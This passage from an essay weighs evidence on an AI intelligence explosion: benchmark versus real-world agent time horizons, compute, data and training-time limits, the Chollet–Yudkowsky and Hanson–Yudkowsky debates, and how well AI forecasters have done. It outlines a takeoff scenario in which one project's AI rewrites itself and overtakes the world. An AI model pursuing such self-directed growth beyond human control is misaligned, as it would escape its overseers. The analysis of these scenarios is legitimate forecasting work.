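In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks overstate the length of task agents can complete in real AI research. Using internal data from two companies, he estimated that agents complete 80% of tasks that are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, even after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolating from benchmark scores would have given nearly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long. Benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, which real research often lacks.

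If the time horizon on real tasks grew as fast as the benchmark horizon but stayed 33 times shorter, it would reach any given level about five doublings later, or 20 months at the recent pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks implied. If that continues, the gap will keep widening, though this is only a few months of data.

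The 80% standard also understates how well the agents do in practice. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November follow-up to the post of the same name, agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. So they complete long tasks fairly often but fail at some short ones. Their success rate also depended heavily on the kind of task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for the systems that run models.

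An agent that often fails can still save a researcher a lot of time, because the researcher can throw away the failures. The success rates also depend on what people delegate, as OpenAI warned (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana*, 2026). The figures understate the agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder jobs as agents get better, and overstate it if researchers learn to avoid the jobs that agents do badly.

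This disagreement explains why people can accept the same benchmark scores and still forecast very different dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that someone may have long timelines because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, or because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI. New record scores should persuade people who hold the first view to shorten their timelines, but not people who hold the second.

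### How far do experiments and computing power limit progress?

Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading company already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if AI could do the work at today's running costs. Companies currently employ thousands. The extra researchers would probably find useful work even if they had to share the same machines for experiments. They could design smaller experiments, analyse old results and check one another's code.

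A sceptic can answer that most of the automated researchers would be waiting for computing power. The data are too poor to show whether labour can replace it. A November survey of 101 OpenAI researchers offers slight evidence. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents for three months. Losing 30% of the computing power seemed about as bad as losing 40% of the people, which suggests that computing power was somewhat scarcer. But the question was hypothetical and concerned a small change, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labour enormously.

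Training time is a separate limit on the speed of takeoff. Training runs can take three months or more, which would allow at most four generations of AI a year if each one needed a new run. The AI Futures Project forecasts a sizeable chance of going from superhuman AI researchers to the automation of all white-collar work within 2027. That would require large gains from very few runs, or without any new run. Chan and colleagues mention repeatedly improving an already trained model as one way around this limit, but they say it is unclear how far this can go.

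Data is another source of disagreement. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Models can make their own training data in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. AI research is partly like this, since an agent can change some training code and see whether the result improves. Biology is much less like this, because experiments have to wait for cells to grow. This is a good reason to expect any intelligence explosion to begin in software, and a fairly good reason to doubt that it would spread to every field at once.

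### Is intelligence one quantity that can explode?

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on a mistake about intelligence. He held that intelligence is always an ability to deal with particular problems in particular surroundings, rather than a quantity stored in a brain that we can turn up. Most of what people can do depends on language, books, tools and other people, so a better brain on its own achieves little. In his view, no individual brain can design a greater intelligence, though our civilisation has been doing so for a long time. Science already improves its own tools, yet Chollet thought it advanced at a roughly steady pace, because problems get harder and large groups of people get harder to coordinate.

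Chollet had relied partly on a theorem that no problem-solving method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replied the same year that the real world, unlike that average, has a great deal of regular structure, which one kind of mind can exploit in many places. People evolved on the savannah and later went to the Moon. Surroundings are clearly important, but chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn physics, so the brain must matter too.

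Chalmers's version of the argument avoids much of this dispute, since it needs only one ability that amplifies itself. But he recognized that other abilities we care about must improve along with it. Otherwise machines might become extraordinarily good at designing machines like themselves and no better at medicine or politics. He called this possibility a correlation obstacle.

Evidence from current models supports both sides. Mother Jones reports that they are superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics, but that OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the code they write for running models. This uneven performance looks more like a collection of skills than one rising quantity. But the same models have improved at mathematics, coding, hacking and writing over the same few years, which is hard to explain if those skills have nothing in common.

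The skill that matters most for a takeoff may be research taste, which is knowing which experiments are worth running. The OpenAI researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, some described working out ideas together with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said Codex had found key insights. Those who worked on later training and on safety still credited people with all of the ideas they named. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage would last. An "uneven" AI may therefore lack the skill that recursive self-improvement most needs, or it may be about to acquire it.

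### What weight do old growth trends deserve?

Thorstad argues that accelerating growth that lasts until machines far surpass humans is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. Income per person in the United States has grown at around 2% a year for well over a century, and electricity, antibiotics and computers did not change that rate for long. Thorstad also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in what computers can do, such as how well they play chess.

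Hanson uses even older trends to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every thousand years or so once they farmed, and every 15 years or so after the industrial revolution. The two transitions sped growth up by factors of about 250 and 67. A third jump of similar size would reduce the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two jumps are very few to extrapolate from, and the numbers for hunters are rough, but the estimates do show that growth has been steady only over recent history.

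Yudkowsky distrusts both uses of history. A trend continues only while its causes do, and human brains did the thinking behind all of these trends. If machines take over the thinking, he would rather reason about how the machines work than ask which past event they resemble. This approach is reasonable in principle, but it also lets a forecaster explain away any inconvenient trend, so it needs independent evidence that the causes have changed.

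The same problem comes up on a scale of months. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster AI progress of the previous year would last. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says that many of his forecasts at the time fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts underestimated progress. In November 2026 forecasters faced a similar choice, because METR had reported an even faster trend lasting about a year at one company.

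### One company or the whole economy?

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff at length on the blog Overcoming Bias. They disagreed about how suddenly it would happen and how widely it would spread.

Yudkowsky expected takeoff to be sudden and local. One project would find a few deep insights into how minds work, its AI would begin rewriting itself, and it could overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. He pointed to human evolution. Human brains are similar in design to chimpanzee brains, yet the small difference gave humans power over every other large animal, and humans gained that power without trading with chimpanzees.

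Hanson expected growth to be gradual in the sense that no single project would get far ahead. He argued that useful minds need an enormous amount of detailed knowledge, which a few insights about design can't replace. Thousands of firms would each produce a little of that knowledge, then sell, copy and build on it. A project that tried to do everything itself would fall behind one that bought from others. Growth would therefore speed up across much of the world at once.

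A network of deployed agents looks much more like what Hanson predicted. An agent that works out how to book a Norwegian ferry can publish the skill, and others can have it the same day. Each improvement is small and practical, and no agent gets far ahead because the skills are written in plain language and easy to copy. Yudkowsky doubted that different AI systems could easily share what they learned, and on this point Hanson has so far been more accurate.

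A network of agents that swap skills lacks the source of growth that Hanson and Yudkowsky each had in mind. In Hanson's picture, the growing economy also builds more and better machines, whereas these agents remain limited by their base models. A handful of companies build new base models, so if a takeoff starts in the model-building loop, it will start inside one or more of those companies. That is closer to Yudkowsky's picture, although he imagined a few clever people rather than companies with thousands of employees and billions of dollars.

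How local a takeoff would be depends partly on whether AI companies sell their best models. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to keep more of their best coding and research systems for internal use. Rivals could use a released system to catch up, and computers that serve customers can't be used for research. Researchers who expected public release said that AI companies need revenue to pay for the next model. If a company sells its best model, the whole economy shares in each gain, as Hanson expected. If it instead keeps the model for a year and uses it to build the next two, publicly deployed agents, such as travel assistants, will be sharing skills while running on models that are well out of date.

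### Who has forecast well so far?

Nobody has a track record on takeoffs, because there hasn't been one. We can only check forecasts of things that might lead to one.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd, August 2025: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a hard maths benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
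| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a famous open maths problem around 2054 | Apparently done in September 2026, but not yet formally validated |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together earn at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI 2027: the largest AI company earns at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

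Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts did better but still underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers an earlier period, using forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, and both groups underestimated AI progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute wrote that its median expert still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

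Forecasts have erred in both directions. Epoch found that forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were mostly close, and some were too high. Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on national output or employment by now. Forecasters can greatly underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be roughly right about the economy. This is a reason to doubt that their record on benchmarks is evidence about takeoff.

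AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, predicted faster progress overall than has occurred so far. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on its measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Todd still considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts, because most others underestimated progress by more than it overestimated it. However, Lifland and colleagues calculate that if METR is right, AI was speeding up AI research about five months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

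The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have changed several times. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but that his median was already 2028 when the scenario came out. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model had. The forecast for automated coding moved to mid-2028 in April 2026, and the 2027 forecast for AI researchers followed in November. The forecasters deserve credit for responding to evidence and publishing these changes. But if a few months of news can move a forecast by a year or more, the evidence doesn't determine the date very precisely.

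AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe do not come from any validated method. It limits this complaint to existential risk and speaks well of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Forecasts of takeoff dates have a firmer basis than catastrophe estimates because they extrapolate from real measurements, but nobody has been able to check whether the measured trends lead to the takeoff that forecasters predict.

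### Forecasters with something to gain

The leaders of AI companies have billions of dollars at stake in their forecasts. They can more easily raise money, hire researchers and get the attention of governments if people believe their product will soon do most human work. They also have some reasons to sound less alarming, since a company that says it is close to losing control of its technology invites regulation.

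The short-range record of these forecasts is mixed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous site that checks prominent predictions, marks several as missed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman expected agents to join the workforce that year. The site's 20% success rate means little, because it had settled only five forecasts by September 2026 and chose the most publicized ones.

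Simply recording Amodei's forecast as "missed" can mislead. The 80% share of merged code that Anthropic reported for May 2026 came after the deadline and covered only one company. Still, taking the forecast literally and adding a year would have been more accurate than dismissing it as salesmanship.

Todd suggests allowing roughly one to three times as long as company leaders forecast, because things they said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher was 18 months away when the company repeated it in September 2026. If the same correction works over longer periods, which nobody has tested, we should expect an automated researcher between March 2028 and March 2031.
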